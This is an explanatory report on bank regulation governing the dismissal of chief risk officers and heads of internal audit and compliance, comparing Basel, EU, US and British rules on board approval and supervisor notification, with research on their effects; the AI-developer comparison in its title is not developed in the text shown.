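# Rules on removing chief risk officers and heads of internal audit, in banks and at AI developers

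## Why the power to dismiss a risk officer is regulated

A chief risk officer (CRO) is the senior manager whose staff measure how much a bank could lose and tell its leaders when they are taking on too much risk. In most companies, a chief executive can dismiss a manager of that rank more or less at will, within the terms of the contract. Many countries do not let a bank's chief executive dismiss the CRO this way, or the head of internal audit, whose staff test whether the bank's other controls work. The board may have to approve the removal first, and the bank may have to explain it to its regulator and, in some places, announce it publicly. Most of these rules date from the years after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Companies that develop advanced AI now have a comparable post, the head of safety, and whether similar rules would suit them is a much newer question.

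### The posts, the board and the supervisor

The "three lines of defence" model is the usual way to describe a bank's controls, and it appears in the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026), among other places. (The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is the international body that sets common standards for banks and their supervisors.) The first line is the units that lend and trade, which are responsible for the risks they take. The second line is risk management, under the CRO, and compliance, whose head watches for breaches of law and regulation. The third line is internal audit, which checks everyone else, including the risk managers. The Committee calls risk management, compliance and internal audit "control functions" and defines them by their independence from management.

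To be independent, the CRO should have no responsibility for any business that earns revenue. The CRO should also not double as finance director, operations chief or head of audit, except where a small bank has no choice. He or she should report directly to the board or its risk committee and be able to meet them without executive directors present. An officer who does the job under another title counts as the CRO as long as the post meets the same conditions.

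The board oversees management, and its make-up varies by country. In a one-tier system, as in Britain and the United States, there is a single board of directors, and the chief executive often sits on it. In a two-tier system such as Germany's, a separate supervisory board with no executive members oversees the managers. EU law covers both arrangements with the phrase "management body in its supervisory function". The Basel Committee declines to favour either system and writes mainly with the one-tier board in mind. When a removal needs board approval, the decision in a two-tier bank is made by people with no management role. In a one-tier bank, the chief executive who wants the CRO gone may have a vote, unless the law or the bank's own rules exclude executives.

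A public authority, known as a supervisor, also oversees the bank. Examples include the European Central Bank for the largest banks in the euro area, and the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) in the United States. Supervisors cannot check every loan, and the Basel Committee notes that good governance may let them rely more on a bank's internal processes. Supervisors therefore also have a stake in whether the CRO can speak freely.

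### What the threat of dismissal does to a warning

Suppose a CRO thinks the bank is lending too fast to property developers. If the CRO is right, the losses will probably show up in three or four years, and shareholders, depositors and perhaps taxpayers will bear them. But a CRO who raises the worry now faces the consequences alone and immediately, because the chief executive has growth targets to meet, the loans are performing, and the warning looks like obstruction. An officer who can lose the job over it has good reason to soften the message, wait for better data, or raise the matter once and then drop it.

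The chief executive's power to dismiss a risk officer can cause this harm even if it is never used. The harm is hard to count because officers who yield to the threat keep their posts, so there is no dismissal to record.

The board also suffers if the chief executive controls the CRO's job. Its members meet a few times a year and depend on the CRO for a view of risk that is independent of the chief executive. Even an honest, reassuring report is worth less to them, because they cannot tell whether the loan book is sound or the CRO is afraid to report problems. A dismissal also discourages others from raising concerns, since the successor and the staff one level down know roughly why the post fell vacant. If the chief executive also picks the successor, he or she can choose someone already unwilling to raise concerns.

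The best-known case is that of Paul Moore, who was head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS. In 2009, after HBOS had needed a rescue, he told a parliamentary committee that he had lost his job after warning that the bank was growing too fast. HBOS denied that this was the reason. That November, Sir David Walker's government-commissioned review of the governance of British banks recommended that a CRO should be removed only if the board agreed beforehand.

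Whistleblower laws mostly protect employees from retaliation for reporting wrongdoing, such as fraud or a breach of the rules. They may not cover a CRO's most useful warnings, which often concern business that is legal but unwise. In such cases, the CRO may have no violation to report, only a difference of judgement with the chief executive, which is ordinarily an acceptable reason to replace a senior manager.

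One argument against these rules is that some CROs are bad at the job. A CRO who objects to everything gives the board as little information as one who objects to nothing, and the chief executive will start making decisions without them. Chief executives also answer for the bank's results and can fairly ask for a team they trust. Rules that only move the decision to the board largely meet this objection, since anyone who can persuade the directors can still have a poor CRO removed. It is less certain how much these rules protect a good CRO. Directors may know the officer's work mainly from what the chief executive tells them, and a board that always defers to the chief executive adds little protection.

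The owners of an ordinary company can run their executives as they like, but the Basel Committee's chapter gives two reasons for public law to intervene in banks. A bank's governance failures can spread to other banks and to the wider economy, and shareholders are not the only people with money at stake. The chapter ranks shareholders' interests below depositors', particularly in retail banks. Shareholders may gladly accept a chief executive who silences doubters for as long as the profits last, but depositors get no share of those profits.

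### The Basel wording and where it came from

The international text on removing a CRO is a single paragraph, 10.107, in the Basel Committee's chapter on corporate governance. The chapter is dated 1 January 2026, but the Committee released it in draft in February 2026, when *Consolidated guidelines and sound practices* (2026) opened a consultation on merging 76 older documents into one online collection. In November the Bank of Japan announced that the Committee had finalised the collection. In the merger, the Committee cut outdated material and added no new expectations. The governance chapter draws on a 1998 paper about internal controls and on the Committee's 2015 principles of corporate governance, which are the source of the rule on CROs.

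In the consultation version the paragraph holds three duties that bear on removal, and a fourth that supports them.

The board or its risk committee must approve the "appointment, dismissal and other changes to the CRO position". A chief executive therefore needs approval to appoint a friend as CRO, or to keep the current CRO but give half of the job to someone else.

The Basel Committee says that a bank that removes its chief risk officer should disclose the removal publicly. It does not ask the bank to publish its reasons, and it sets no deadline for the disclosure.

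The bank should discuss the reasons for the removal with its supervisor. This discussion does not give the supervisor a veto, and it need not take place before the removal. The paragraph also makes no provision for the officer's account, which may well differ from the bank's.

Finally, the board or the risk committee should review and approve the CRO's performance, pay and budget. Without this, the other duties would be easy to evade, because a chief executive who can halve the CRO's bonus and freeze hiring has most of the leverage that the power of dismissal would give.

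Disclosure and discussion with the supervisor apply only when a chief risk officer (CRO) is "removed", which on a literal reading excludes a CRO who resigns under pressure. The Basel paragraph covers only CROs, and internal audit has a separate chapter.

The rule predates the 2015 text. The Basel Committee published *Principles for enhancing corporate governance* in October 2010, less than a year after the Walker Review, in response to governance failings that the crisis had exposed. The Committee listed the independence of risk management, "including a chief risk officer or equivalent", among the areas it had strengthened. The 2010 principles called for the board to approve any removal in advance, and for the bank to disclose it as a general rule and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

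The Basel Committee replaced those principles in 2015, but the 2010 formula remains in a more important document, its *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024). This is the Committee's minimum standard for supervision, meant for every country and every bank. Under a criterion in Principle 15, on risk management, supervisors require "larger and more complex banks" to have a CRO or an equivalent. If such a bank removes its CRO "for any reason", it should have "the prior approval of the board" and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. The removal "generally should be disclosed publicly".

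Neither of the two Basel wordings is stricter on every point. The Core Principles require *prior* approval, so a board cannot simply ratify a dismissal afterwards. The 2015 wording, now in the consolidated chapter, lacks the word "prior". It also lets a risk committee decide in place of the full board, which could help or hurt the officer depending on who sits on the committee. But it covers appointments and changes to the post as well as removals, and it omits the word "generally", which gives banks under the Core Principles some room not to disclose a removal. When the Basel Committee revised the Core Principles in 2024, it brought the criteria on corporate governance and disclosure closer to the 2015 text, but the sentence on CROs, which is in the section on risk management, kept its older wording.

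### How binding each kind of text is

The Basel Committee has no supranational authority, and by its own account its decisions have "no legal force", so a bank that dismisses its CRO without telling anyone has not broken any Basel law. Basel texts take effect when a country writes them into its own rules, and countries face more pressure to adopt some kinds of text than others. According to the Committee's *Basel Consolidated Guidelines*, outside assessors use the Core Principles to judge how well a country supervises its banks, usually in a programme run by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Guidelines are exempt from these assessments, including the governance chapter and its paragraph 10.107, which contains the wording that always expects disclosure.

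Even assessments against the Core Principles check the rules on removing CROs only loosely. Assessors are supposed to look at practice as well as law, but they give each principle a single grade, on a four-grade scale from "compliant" to "non-compliant". Principle 15 has fifteen essential criteria, on subjects ranging from stress tests to internal pricing, and only part of one covers the removal of the CRO. The Basel Committee tells assessors not to treat the criteria as a checklist, and a country with no rule on removal could still earn "largely compliant" if assessors considered the gap minor and the system sound overall.

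Regional and national texts have more force, though again it varies.

| Kind of text | Whom it addresses | What can follow if a bank or country departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| US regulation | Banks, directly | The agency can order the bank to comply and can fine it |
| EU directive | Member states, which must turn it into national law | The supervisor enforces the national law against the bank; the European Commission can take a state that fails to legislate to court |
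| Guidelines of the European Banking Authority (EBA) | National supervisors and banks | A supervisor that does not intend to comply must tell the EBA and give reasons |
| US supervisory guidance | Banks | No enforcement action on the strength of the guidance alone |
| Basel Core Principles | Countries and their supervisors | A lower grade from the IMF and World Bank |
| Basel guidelines | Supervisors and banks, large international ones above all | No formal assessment |

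The Capital Requirements Directive, the main EU law on the governance of banks, forbids the removal of a bank's head of risk management without prior approval from the management body in its supervisory function. This rule began as a recommendation but is now an obligation that each member state has to put into its own law. The EBA's guidelines add detail. Under EU law, banks and supervisors must "make every effort" to comply with them, which is weaker than a requirement to comply, although a bank whose supervisor has adopted the guidelines will find it awkward to ignore them.

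In the United States, a document's name does not always show whether it is binding. US agencies confirmed in 2021 that supervisory guidance lacks the force of law, though examiners may still cite it as an example of sound practice. But the OCC's 2014 risk governance standards for large banks, which also affect who may remove a chief risk executive, are enforceable even though they are called "guidelines". The OCC issued them under a statute that allows it to demand a plan from a bank that falls short, and to issue a formal order if the bank does not submit the plan or carry it out.

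## Board approval before a removal

The most common protection for a CRO is a requirement that the board approve the removal, which means the chief executive has to persuade the directors first. The Basel paragraph covers this in one sentence, and the binding EU and US rules for banks are not much longer. They specify which body must agree but leave most of the procedure to the bank, although much of the protection depends on that procedure.

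### How a removal reaches the board

The chief executive usually proposes the removal, but EU and US banking rules do not limit who can do so. A chair or risk committee that finds the CRO too timid can start the same procedure. Paragraph 174 of the EBA's *Consultation Paper on Draft revised Guidelines on internal governance under Directive 2013/36/EU* (2025) would have banks document their process for appointing the head of a control function and for withdrawing that person's responsibilities. A written process will make it harder for a chief executive to improvise a faster one to remove a particular officer they find difficult.

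Neither the EU directive nor the US banking rules specify what information the chief executive must give the directors to help them decide on a removal, and neither gives the officer a right to reply. In a bad case, the directors hear a short account from the person who wants the removal, at the end of a long meeting and without the officer in the room.

Directors who are asked to approve the removal of a chief risk officer (CRO) can compare the stated reasons with earlier reports from the bank's risk managers. The OCC's standards for large US banks require risk managers to tell the board or its risk committee about significant cases in which their view of a risk differs from the chief executive's. They must also report significant cases in which the chief executive departs from the bank's risk framework or lets business units ignore it. If a CRO reported three such disagreements in a year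 and the chief executive now complains that the CRO communicates badly, the directors can ask whether the disagreements led to the complaint. If the CRO reported none, the record is less useful, because a CRO who fears dismissal may not have reported disagreements.

Under the OCC's standards, the body that votes on removing the chief risk executive also approves that officer's annual pay, so its pay decisions are also on record. If a board approved a generous bonus in January and hears in March that the officer is incompetent, it should want an explanation.

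The outcome of the board's vote can depend on whether executive directors may take part. Suppose a single board has eleven directors, three of them executives, and a decision needs six votes. If the three executives vote for the removal, the chief executive needs the support of only three of the eight non-executives. If executives cannot vote, the chief executive needs six. The EU phrase "management body in its supervisory function" describes a role rather than a list of people, so it does not settle whether executives on a single board can vote.

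The timing of the board's approval matters as much as the vote count. If the chief executive dismisses the CRO first and asks the board afterwards, the directors are deciding whether to reverse a dismissal. By then the bank has cut off the CRO's access to its systems, the staff know, and there may be a successor. Directors who refuse must bring back a CRO whom the chief executive has publicly rejected, and they may lose the chief executive over it. Refusing is much easier if the approval has to come first, because the CRO is still at work and few people need to learn of the proposal.

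Neither Article 76 nor the OCC's standards have an exception for emergencies such as suspected fraud. A bank probably does not need one, because it can suspend an officer on full pay for the few days it takes to call a board meeting.

### The European Union extends the vote to three posts

As first adopted, Article 76(5) of *Directive 2013/36/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), the Capital Requirements Directive, required prior board approval to remove the head of risk management, but not the heads of compliance or internal audit. It also gave the head of risk management direct access to the supervisory side of the board "where necessary".

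The EBA's guidelines covered those two posts. Under the 2021 version, banks "should" not remove the head of any control function without prior approval, and "must" not remove the head of risk management without it. Only the second requirement was based on the directive. A bank that dismissed its head of internal audit on the chief executive's decision alone therefore did not breach Article 76, but it did depart from a guideline that its supervisor may well have adopted.

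The amending directive CRD VI (Directive (EU) 2024/1619, 2024) removed that difference. It adds Article 76(6), which forbids removing the head of risk management, compliance or internal audit without prior approval from the management body in its supervisory function. Member states had until 10 January 2026 to write the change into national law and had to apply it from 11 January.

That date matters to officers because a directive binds states. If a country legislates late, a head of compliance normally cannot invoke Article 76(6) against a private bank and has to rely on older national rules and the EBA's guidelines.

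CRD VI also makes the vote more useful by strengthening the position of the three officers. Their functions must be independent of the executive members of the management body and of senior management. The directive now gives them direct access to the board in its supervisory function and omits the words "where necessary", so nobody can ask them to show that a meeting is needed. The remuneration committee directly oversees their pay, or the board in its supervisory function does so if there is no such committee.

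A smaller bank may still give risk management or compliance to a senior person who has other tasks, if there is no conflict of interest. The board's vote then seems to protect only part of that person's job. A bank whose head of legal affairs also runs compliance would need board approval to take compliance away, but Article 76(6) would not stop it from dismissing the same person as head of legal affairs. Internal audit is different because the new text forbids banks from combining it with any other business line or control function.

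Article 91a, another part of the amendment, requires banks to check periodically that the holders of key posts are still of good repute and have the knowledge, skills and experience for the work. If an officer fails, the bank must remove the officer or take steps to make him or her suitable. A chief executive without a good reason for a dismissal could try to find one in such a review. CRD VI does not exempt these removals from the board's vote, and board members would do well to ask who requested the review and who carried it out.

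The EBA's draft of August 2025 would bring its guidelines into line with CRD VI. Paragraph 174 of the draft says that the heads of risk, compliance and audit "must not" be removed without the board's prior approval. It also says that supervisors of significant banks should be told promptly about the approval and the main reasons for the removal. The consultation closed on 7 November 2025, and the EBA does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. Until it does, the 2021 guidelines remain in force, and in countries that have transposed CRD VI, the law on heads of compliance and audit is stricter than the guidelines.

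Article 76 of the directive makes more difference where the CRO is an employee one level below the management board, whom the chief executive could otherwise dismiss like any other senior manager. In a German bank, the CRO is often a member of the management board, and only the supervisory board can dismiss management board members, even without Article 76.

### The United States covers the bank but not its parent

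The OCC's standards, in Appendix D to part 30 of its regulations, apply to national banks and federal savings associations with at least $50 billion in assets, and to certain smaller ones. The board or its risk committee approves "all decisions regarding the appointment or removal" of a chief risk executive, the OCC's name for a CRO. The audit committee approves these decisions for the chief audit executive, who leads internal audit. Both posts are one level below the chief executive.

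The head of internal audit has firmer protection than the chief risk executive. US law bars executives from the audit committees of large banks, so the chief executive has no vote there. The full board can decide whether to remove the chief risk executive, and the chief executive usually has a seat on it. Many national banks are subsidiaries whose boards also include executives of the parent company. The OCC requires only two of a bank's directors to be independent, and at a bank that met only this minimum, the other directors could easily outvote them.

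The OCC does not name the head of compliance in its standards. But a bank may have several chief risk executives, and the standards cover compliance risk, so a head of compliance who leads a risk unit at the right level may qualify as one. The standards also lack the word "prior", but the natural reading is that approval comes first, because a board that learns of a dismissal afterwards has not approved the decision.

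Most large US banks belong to a holding company, which the Federal Reserve supervises under Regulation YY. A holding company with $100 billion or more in assets must appoint a CRO with experience managing risk at large, complex firms. The CRO must report to both the risk committee and the chief executive, and the company must keep the CRO's pay consistent with giving an objective view of its risks. Regulation YY has no provision on who may remove the CRO.

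If one person is CRO of both the holding company and the bank, the OCC's standards require a vote to remove them from the bank post, but no federal rule requires one for the holding company post. The double reporting line offers some protection, because a risk committee that regularly hears from its CRO will notice a replacement, though perhaps only after the decision has been made.

The OCC has proposed raising the threshold for its standards from $50 billion to $700 billion, after first considering $500 billion (Federal Register, 2025). The number of covered banks would fall from 38 to eight, or from 31 to five if each group of affiliated banks is counted as one.

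The OCC mainly argues that the standards are too prescriptive for all but the largest banks and take up directors' time with administration. Its examples are the approval of the risk framework, the statement of how much risk the bank will accept, and the programme for managing talent. They do not include the vote on removing a chief risk executive, but that requirement would also end for the 30 banks because none of the standards would apply to them any longer. The OCC could still apply the standards to a smaller bank with highly complex or risky operations, but expects to do so only in extraordinary circumstances.

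The proposal also points to other laws that encourage good governance, including Regulation YY, but Regulation YY does not require a board vote to remove a CRO. A bank could keep the vote in its own rules, and many probably would, though the board could change those rules.

Comments closed on 2 March 2026. Some addressed whether the OCC should keep parts of the standards for the excluded banks, and whether it should rescind the whole document or reissue it as guidance. The threshold in the regulation was still $50 billion on 24 August 2026, and the OCC does not appear to have adopted a final rule since then.

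In October 2023 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered banks, proposed extending such governance standards to smaller banks, starting at $10 billion in assets. The proposal drew partly on the OCC's standards. The FDIC withdrew it in March 2025.

In August 2026, the OCC and FDIC also told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). A missing board vote is hard to present as a financial risk before there are losses, so examiners may pay less attention to it, even at the eight banks that would remain.

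### A stricter vote for investment funds

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, has a stronger rule. Rule 38a-1, adopted in December 2003, requires every registered investment fund to have a chief compliance officer. Only the fund's board can remove this officer, and its decision needs the approval of a majority of the directors who have no ties to the fund's management, such as employment by the firm that manages its money.

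Requiring a majority of the independent directors, as well as a majority of the full board, can change the result. Suppose a fund has eight directors: two who work for the management firm and six who are independent. The two insiders and three of the independents vote to remove the compliance officer. Five votes out of eight would be enough for an ordinary decision, but three out of six is not a majority of the independent directors, so the officer stays. A bank under the OCC's standards could remove its chief risk executive with the same votes.

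Rule 38a-1 has two more provisions that support the vote. The compliance officer must meet the independent directors at least once a year with no one else present. The rule also forbids the fund's officers, directors and employees, and those of its management firm, from coercing or misleading the compliance officer. Pressure that stops short of dismissal can therefore break the rule.

The SEC was strict because most funds have few or no employees of their own, and the compliance officer often works for the firm whose conduct he or she has to check. This arrangement also limits the protection, because the rule controls who holds the post at the fund but not the officer's employment contract with the management firm. If the firm ends that contract, the board can insist on keeping the officer in the post, but someone else may have to pay the salary.

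The best comparison of rules outside the EU and the United States dates from 2013, when the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published its *Thematic Review on Risk Governance*. The FSB brings together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from the major economies, and it surveyed its members for the review. In its main account of their practices, the review named only Singapore as expecting the board to approve the dismissal of a CRO. It named Singapore, Hong Kong and Indonesia as requiring the audit committee to approve the dismissal of the head of internal audit.

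| Rule | Posts covered | Who approves the removal | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 76(5), 2013 text | Head of risk management | Management body in its supervisory function | Before the removal |
| EU, Article 76(6), to be applied from 11 January 2026 | Heads of risk management, compliance and internal audit | Management body in its supervisory function | Before the removal |
| OCC standards | Chief risk executive | Board or risk committee | On the decision to remove; the word "prior" does not appear |
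| OCC standards | Chief audit executive | Audit committee | On the decision to remove; the word "prior" does not appear |
| Federal Reserve, Regulation YY | CRO of a large holding company | No rule | No rule |
| SEC, Rule 38a-1 | Chief compliance officer of a fund | Fund board, including a majority of its independent directors | No removal without approval |
| Singapore, as of 2013 | CRO | Board | Not stated by the FSB |
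| Singapore, Hong Kong and Indonesia, as of 2013 | Head of internal audit | Audit committee | Not stated by the FSB |

### What researchers have measured

Most of the evidence on whether control over dismissal makes a difference concerns internal audit, and most of it comes from companies in general, not banks. The study closest to this question is *Serving Two Masters* (2010) by Lawrence Abbott, Susan Parker and Gary Peters. They surveyed the heads of internal audit at 134 large US companies and asked how much the audit committee, rather than management, controlled the audit function. Their measure combined whom the head of audit reported to, who could dismiss him or her, and who controlled the budget. They also looked at how the auditors spent their time.

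Where the audit committee had more control, internal audit spent a larger share of its budget on testing internal controls. The association was strong, and it fits the idea that people who can dismiss an auditor also influence what the auditor examines. Auditors who answer mainly to managers may get other work, such as finding savings or advising on projects, which is useful but gives the board less information about what could go wrong.

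The survey cannot show that the power to dismiss caused the extra testing. Abbott, Parker and Peters combined that power with reporting lines and budgets, which tend to go together, and they compared companies at one point in time. A board that cares about controls may both keep the power to dismiss for itself and ask for more testing. If so, a chief executive's agreement to put removals to a board vote would change very little at a company whose board does not care about controls.

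In a later survey, *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (2016), Abbott, Parker, Peters and Brian Daugherty used 189 responses from heads of internal audit at large US companies. They compared audit staff's competence and independence from management with signs that managers had manipulated reported earnings. Independence was associated with better financial reporting only if the audit staff were also competent. The same may be true of risk officers, and protecting a weak CRO from dismissal probably adds little. But the study has the same limits as the earlier one, and earnings manipulation is quite different from the risks that cause banks to fail.

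For CROs, the closest evidence concerns reporting lines. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid, in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), compared US banks during 2007 and 2008. Banks whose CRO reported directly to the board lost less share value and had better returns on equity than banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive or someone else. More conventional measures, such as the proportion of independent directors, did not predict better performance. This suggests that a direct reporting line to the board helped banks in the crisis. It does not show the effect of a board vote on dismissal, because a CRO can report to the board and still be removable by the chief executive. Cautious banks may also have been more likely to choose that reporting line.

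The FSB's review covered banks directly, but it measured their practices, not the results. Supervisors graded firms against common criteria in seven areas. Nearly half the firms failed to meet all the criteria for the risk management function, and the share was nearly 65 percent in emerging and developing economies. The FSB counted the procedure for dismissing a CRO as part of that officer's standing in the firm, but its main findings do not give the share of firms that required a vote. The grades could also have been generous, because supervisors were assessing banks they had been responsible for.

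The paper observed that internal audit had long had stronger governance than risk management, and that firms were only then bringing their risk functions up to the same standard. The EU directive protected the two roles in the opposite order, starting with the head of risk management in 2013 and adding the head of internal audit more than a decade later.

No published study appears to isolate the effect of the board vote. The OCC's proposal could provide a rough test, since 30 banks would lose the requirement and eight would keep it. But the 30 banks would lose the rest of the standards at the same time, and the other eight would be much larger, so researchers would struggle to separate the effect of the vote from those differences.

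### Boards that defer to the chief executive

One objection to requiring board approval is that a board loyal to the chief executive will approve any removal, making the vote a formality. There is good evidence that boards rarely refuse. Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach, in *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2013), read the board minutes of eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. The boards disagreed with the chief executive on 2.5 percent of issues and considered only one option on 99 percent. A proposal to remove a chief risk officer would normally also reach directors as a single option.

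Independent directors do not always restrain a chief executive. *Co-opted Boards* (2014), by Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen, measured the share of directors at large US companies who had joined after the chief executive took office. As that share rose, chief executives became less likely to lose their jobs over poor results, and their pay went up. Directors who met the formal test of independence but had joined under the current chief executive were weaker monitors than those who were already on the board. A long-serving chief executive may therefore have a board that satisfies every rule on composition and still approves whatever he or she proposes. The study did not look at votes on risk officers, and directors might take more or less care over those.

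A board can also hear an officer's warnings and still not protect the officer. Michael Roseman, former CRO of the broker MF Global, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in 2012 that he had taken his concerns about the firm's European government bonds to the directors and the chief executive, Jon Corzine. The firm replaced him in early 2011, the bond positions kept growing, and it filed for bankruptcy that October. MF Global was not a bank, and the OCC's standards did not yet exist, but a compulsory board vote seems unlikely to have saved Roseman's job, since the directors already knew his views.

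Requiring a board vote can make a bad removal safer for a chief executive who controls the board. When a supervisor asks why the chief risk officer left, the chief executive can answer that the whole board considered the matter and agreed, instead of having to justify the decision alone.

The low rate of refusals is only weak evidence that the approval rule is ineffective. Chief executives can usually guess how a vote will go and will not propose a removal that they expect to lose, so the minutes will not record the removals that a working rule prevents. Some of the proposals that do reach the board will also be justified. A board that approved every removal in ten years might have been captive, or it might have seen only the reasonable cases. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach also found some active oversight by directors, who in 63 percent of meetings asked for more information, took an initiative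 of their own or failed to vote with the chief executive at least once.

The vote also makes more people answerable for the removal. Directors who are on record as voting to remove a CRO can't say after a loss that they had no part in the departure. If the CRO had warned about the loss, shareholders, supervisors and courts may ask what the directors knew. Directors who would let a dismissal pass without comment may therefore hesitate to vote for one. The size of this effect is uncertain, because bank directors seldom face personal consequences for a bad decision.

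The objection is strong when the full board votes after hearing only the chief executive's account, which the OCC's standards allow for a chief risk executive. It is weaker if executives cannot vote and the directors know the officer well enough to judge the complaint for themselves. Rule 38a-1 comes closest to meeting both conditions, because it requires separate approval by a majority of the independent directors and a yearly private meeting between them and the officer. The new Article 76(6) gives heads of control functions direct access to the supervisory side of the board, but it sets no minimum number of meetings, and an officer already in trouble may be reluctant to ask for one.

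## Notice to the supervisor, and whether it may object

A chief executive who has the board's support may still have to explain a removal to the bank's supervisor. Usually the bank only has to inform the supervisor, which can ask questions but cannot stop the removal. In 2014 the central bank of Bahrain proposed a rule that would have let it block removals, but dropped the proposal after the country's banks objected.

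### What a notice rule has to settle

What the supervisor learns depends mostly on which events trigger the notice. If a bank must report only dismissals, its chief executive can offer the CRO a choice between resigning with a good reference and being dismissed without one. If the CRO resigns, the bank has nothing to report. A rule that covers every departure closes this loophole. It also produces notices about retirements and moves to better jobs, but a bank seldom changes its CRO, so this adds little paperwork. The supervisor can also notice that a bank has lost three CROs in four years, even if the bank attributed each resignation to personal reasons.

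If the chief executive's office writes the notice, the supervisor gets the chief executive's version of events. If the chair of the risk or audit committee has to sign it, a director who may have had doubts must endorse the stated reasons, and the supervisor knows whom to call if those reasons do not make sense. The main banking rules do not require the notice to include the officer's own account.

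Some rules require immediate notice, and others allow a few days. Irish insurers must notify their central bank immediately when someone stops performing a role that needed its prior approval, under a provision reproduced in Better Regulation's *Regulation 45 Fit and proper requirements*. Licensed financial firms in the British Virgin Islands have seven days to report a senior officer's resignation, with the reason and circumstances, according to Mondaq's *Senior officer resignations*.

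A supervisor that is told of a planned removal can ask the board to wait while it looks into the matter. If it is told only a week after the removal, it can still question everyone involved, but the officer has left and may already have signed a settlement with the bank.

The supervisor learns more if the notice must describe the circumstances of the removal as well as the reason. A bank can give its reason in one line, for example that the board wanted a different style of leadership. If the CRO had objected to a large property loan three weeks earlier, an account of the circumstances would have to include that. A chief executive who invents reasons in a written notice also takes a risk. In Britain, for instance, knowingly misleading the financial regulators is a crime. But that risk deters only if somebody at the supervisor reads the notice and follows it up.

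### Three Basel texts for three officers

The Basel Committee has a different notice rule for each of the three heads of control functions. The rule for CROs is the narrowest because it covers only removals. The Committee does not specify who at the bank should discuss the reasons for a CRO's removal with the supervisor.

The rule for heads of internal audit is paragraph 10.88 of the Basel Committee's *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026). It applies "whenever the head of the internal audit function ceases to act in this capacity", which includes resignation, retirement and a transfer within the bank. The audit committee or senior management should tell the supervisor about the departure and "its circumstances". The paragraph calls for prompt notice of a new appointment and introduces departures with "similarly", so the natural reading is that notice of a departure should be prompt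 too. The paragraph also suggests that the supervisor consider meeting the former head of audit.

The Committee accepts a notice from either the audit committee or senior management, which weakens the rule because the two may have quite different views of why the auditor left. A bank whose managers wanted the auditor gone can let those managers write the explanation.

The Basel Committee's *Compliance functions* (2026) says a bank should inform its supervisor when its head of compliance takes up or leaves the post, and give the reasons for a departure. This also covers resignations. An international bank should do the same for its local compliance officers, informing the supervisor in the country where they work. If a bank based in Paris replaces its head of compliance in Singapore, it should tell the Singapore authorities and explain why. Neither the text on CROs nor the one on heads of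 internal audit has an equivalent rule for local officers.

Under the same paragraph, the bank informs the board as well as the supervisor. The board doesn't have to agree, so on this wording a head of compliance could lose the job before the directors knew of it. This chapter therefore gives the head of compliance broad protection through notice but little through board approval.

If a bank's CRO, head of internal audit and head of compliance all resigned after the same quarrel with the chief executive, the Basel texts, read literally, would have the bank explain to the supervisor why the heads of audit and compliance left. They would not have it explain the CRO's departure, because the CRO was not removed. There is no obvious policy reason for this difference. It probably exists because the Committee wrote the three texts at different times, for compliance in 2005, internal audit in 2012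 and CROs in 2015, and the differences remained when the texts were merged.

The chapter on internal audit also explains most clearly what a supervisor can do when it learns of a departure. Supervisors should regularly assess whether internal audit has enough standing and authority in the bank, and a suspicious departure is relevant evidence. If the supervisor concludes that the function is inadequate, it should require the board to produce a written plan to fix it, and ask for changes if the plan is not good enough. The weakness may also affect the supervisor's view of how risky the bank is. If the bank is international, the supervisor should consider sharing its concerns with its counterparts abroad.

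These measures are all meant to repair the audit function, and none of them reinstates the auditor. They can still make a chief executive hesitate, because a bank that its supervisor considers riskier can expect closer inspection and perhaps higher capital requirements.

### Europe's limited duty and Britain's forms

In the EU, the duty to tell the supervisor promptly about an approved removal and the main reasons for it comes from the EBA's guidelines, not the Capital Requirements Directive. The *Consultation Paper on Guidelines on Internal Governance* keeps the 2021 guidelines' sentence on this duty.

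The sentence covers risk management, compliance and internal audit, which improves on the Basel texts, but it has two gaps. The board's approval of a removal triggers the notice, so a resignation that never went to a vote does not require one. The duty also applies only to significant institutions, broadly those that matter to a national or the global financial system, plus others that national authorities choose for their size or complexity. A CRO at a medium-sized savings bank is still protected by the board's vote, but the EBA does not expect the bank to tell its supervisor about the removal.

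The EBA's wording also leaves open whether the notice must arrive before the officer goes. The bank reports the board's approval of the removal, which can come weeks before the removal takes effect. In that case, a bank that reported the vote the next day would give the supervisor time to raise questions. If the removal took effect on the day of the vote, even a prompt notice would come too late for that.

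In Britain, a bank's CRO, head of internal audit and head of compliance all hold "senior management functions", posts that a person can take up only with a regulator's approval. When one of them stops performing the function, for whatever reason, the bank has seven business days to send Form C to the regulator that designated the function. The form includes the reason for the departure.

If the bank has dismissed or suspended the officer, or the officer resigned while under investigation, the form counts as "qualified". The bank must alert the regulator as soon as practicable once it has reason to think it will send a qualified form, rather than wait for the seven days to run. This faster procedure is mainly meant to warn regulators about people who may be unfit to work elsewhere in finance. It also happens to help a CRO in dispute with the chief executive, because the regulator learns of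 a dismissal quickly, whoever was at fault. If a CRO loses an argument and resigns with a clean record, the bank sends only the ordinary form.

The British duty to notify is also limited to senior managers. Each year the bank itself certifies a larger group of staff below them as fit for their work. It has no general duty to notify a regulator when one of these people stops performing a certified role, even if it refused to renew the certificate because it considers the person unfit. A chief executive could therefore weaken a CRO who remains in post by replacing the people who work for the CRO, and the bank would not have to file a Form C.

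### The gap in US bank rules

No general US banking rule appears to require a bank to tell its supervisor that it has removed its CRO. The OCC's standards require a vote but no notice to the OCC, and Regulation YY does not cover removal.

The closest federal rules cover the appointment of a successor. Section 5.51 of the OCC's regulations and section 225.72 of the Federal Reserve's require certain institutions to notify the agency before they appoint a senior executive officer or move an existing one into a different executive post, and the agency can disapprove the choice. These rules will usually cover a new CRO because they apply to officers who take a major part in making policy.

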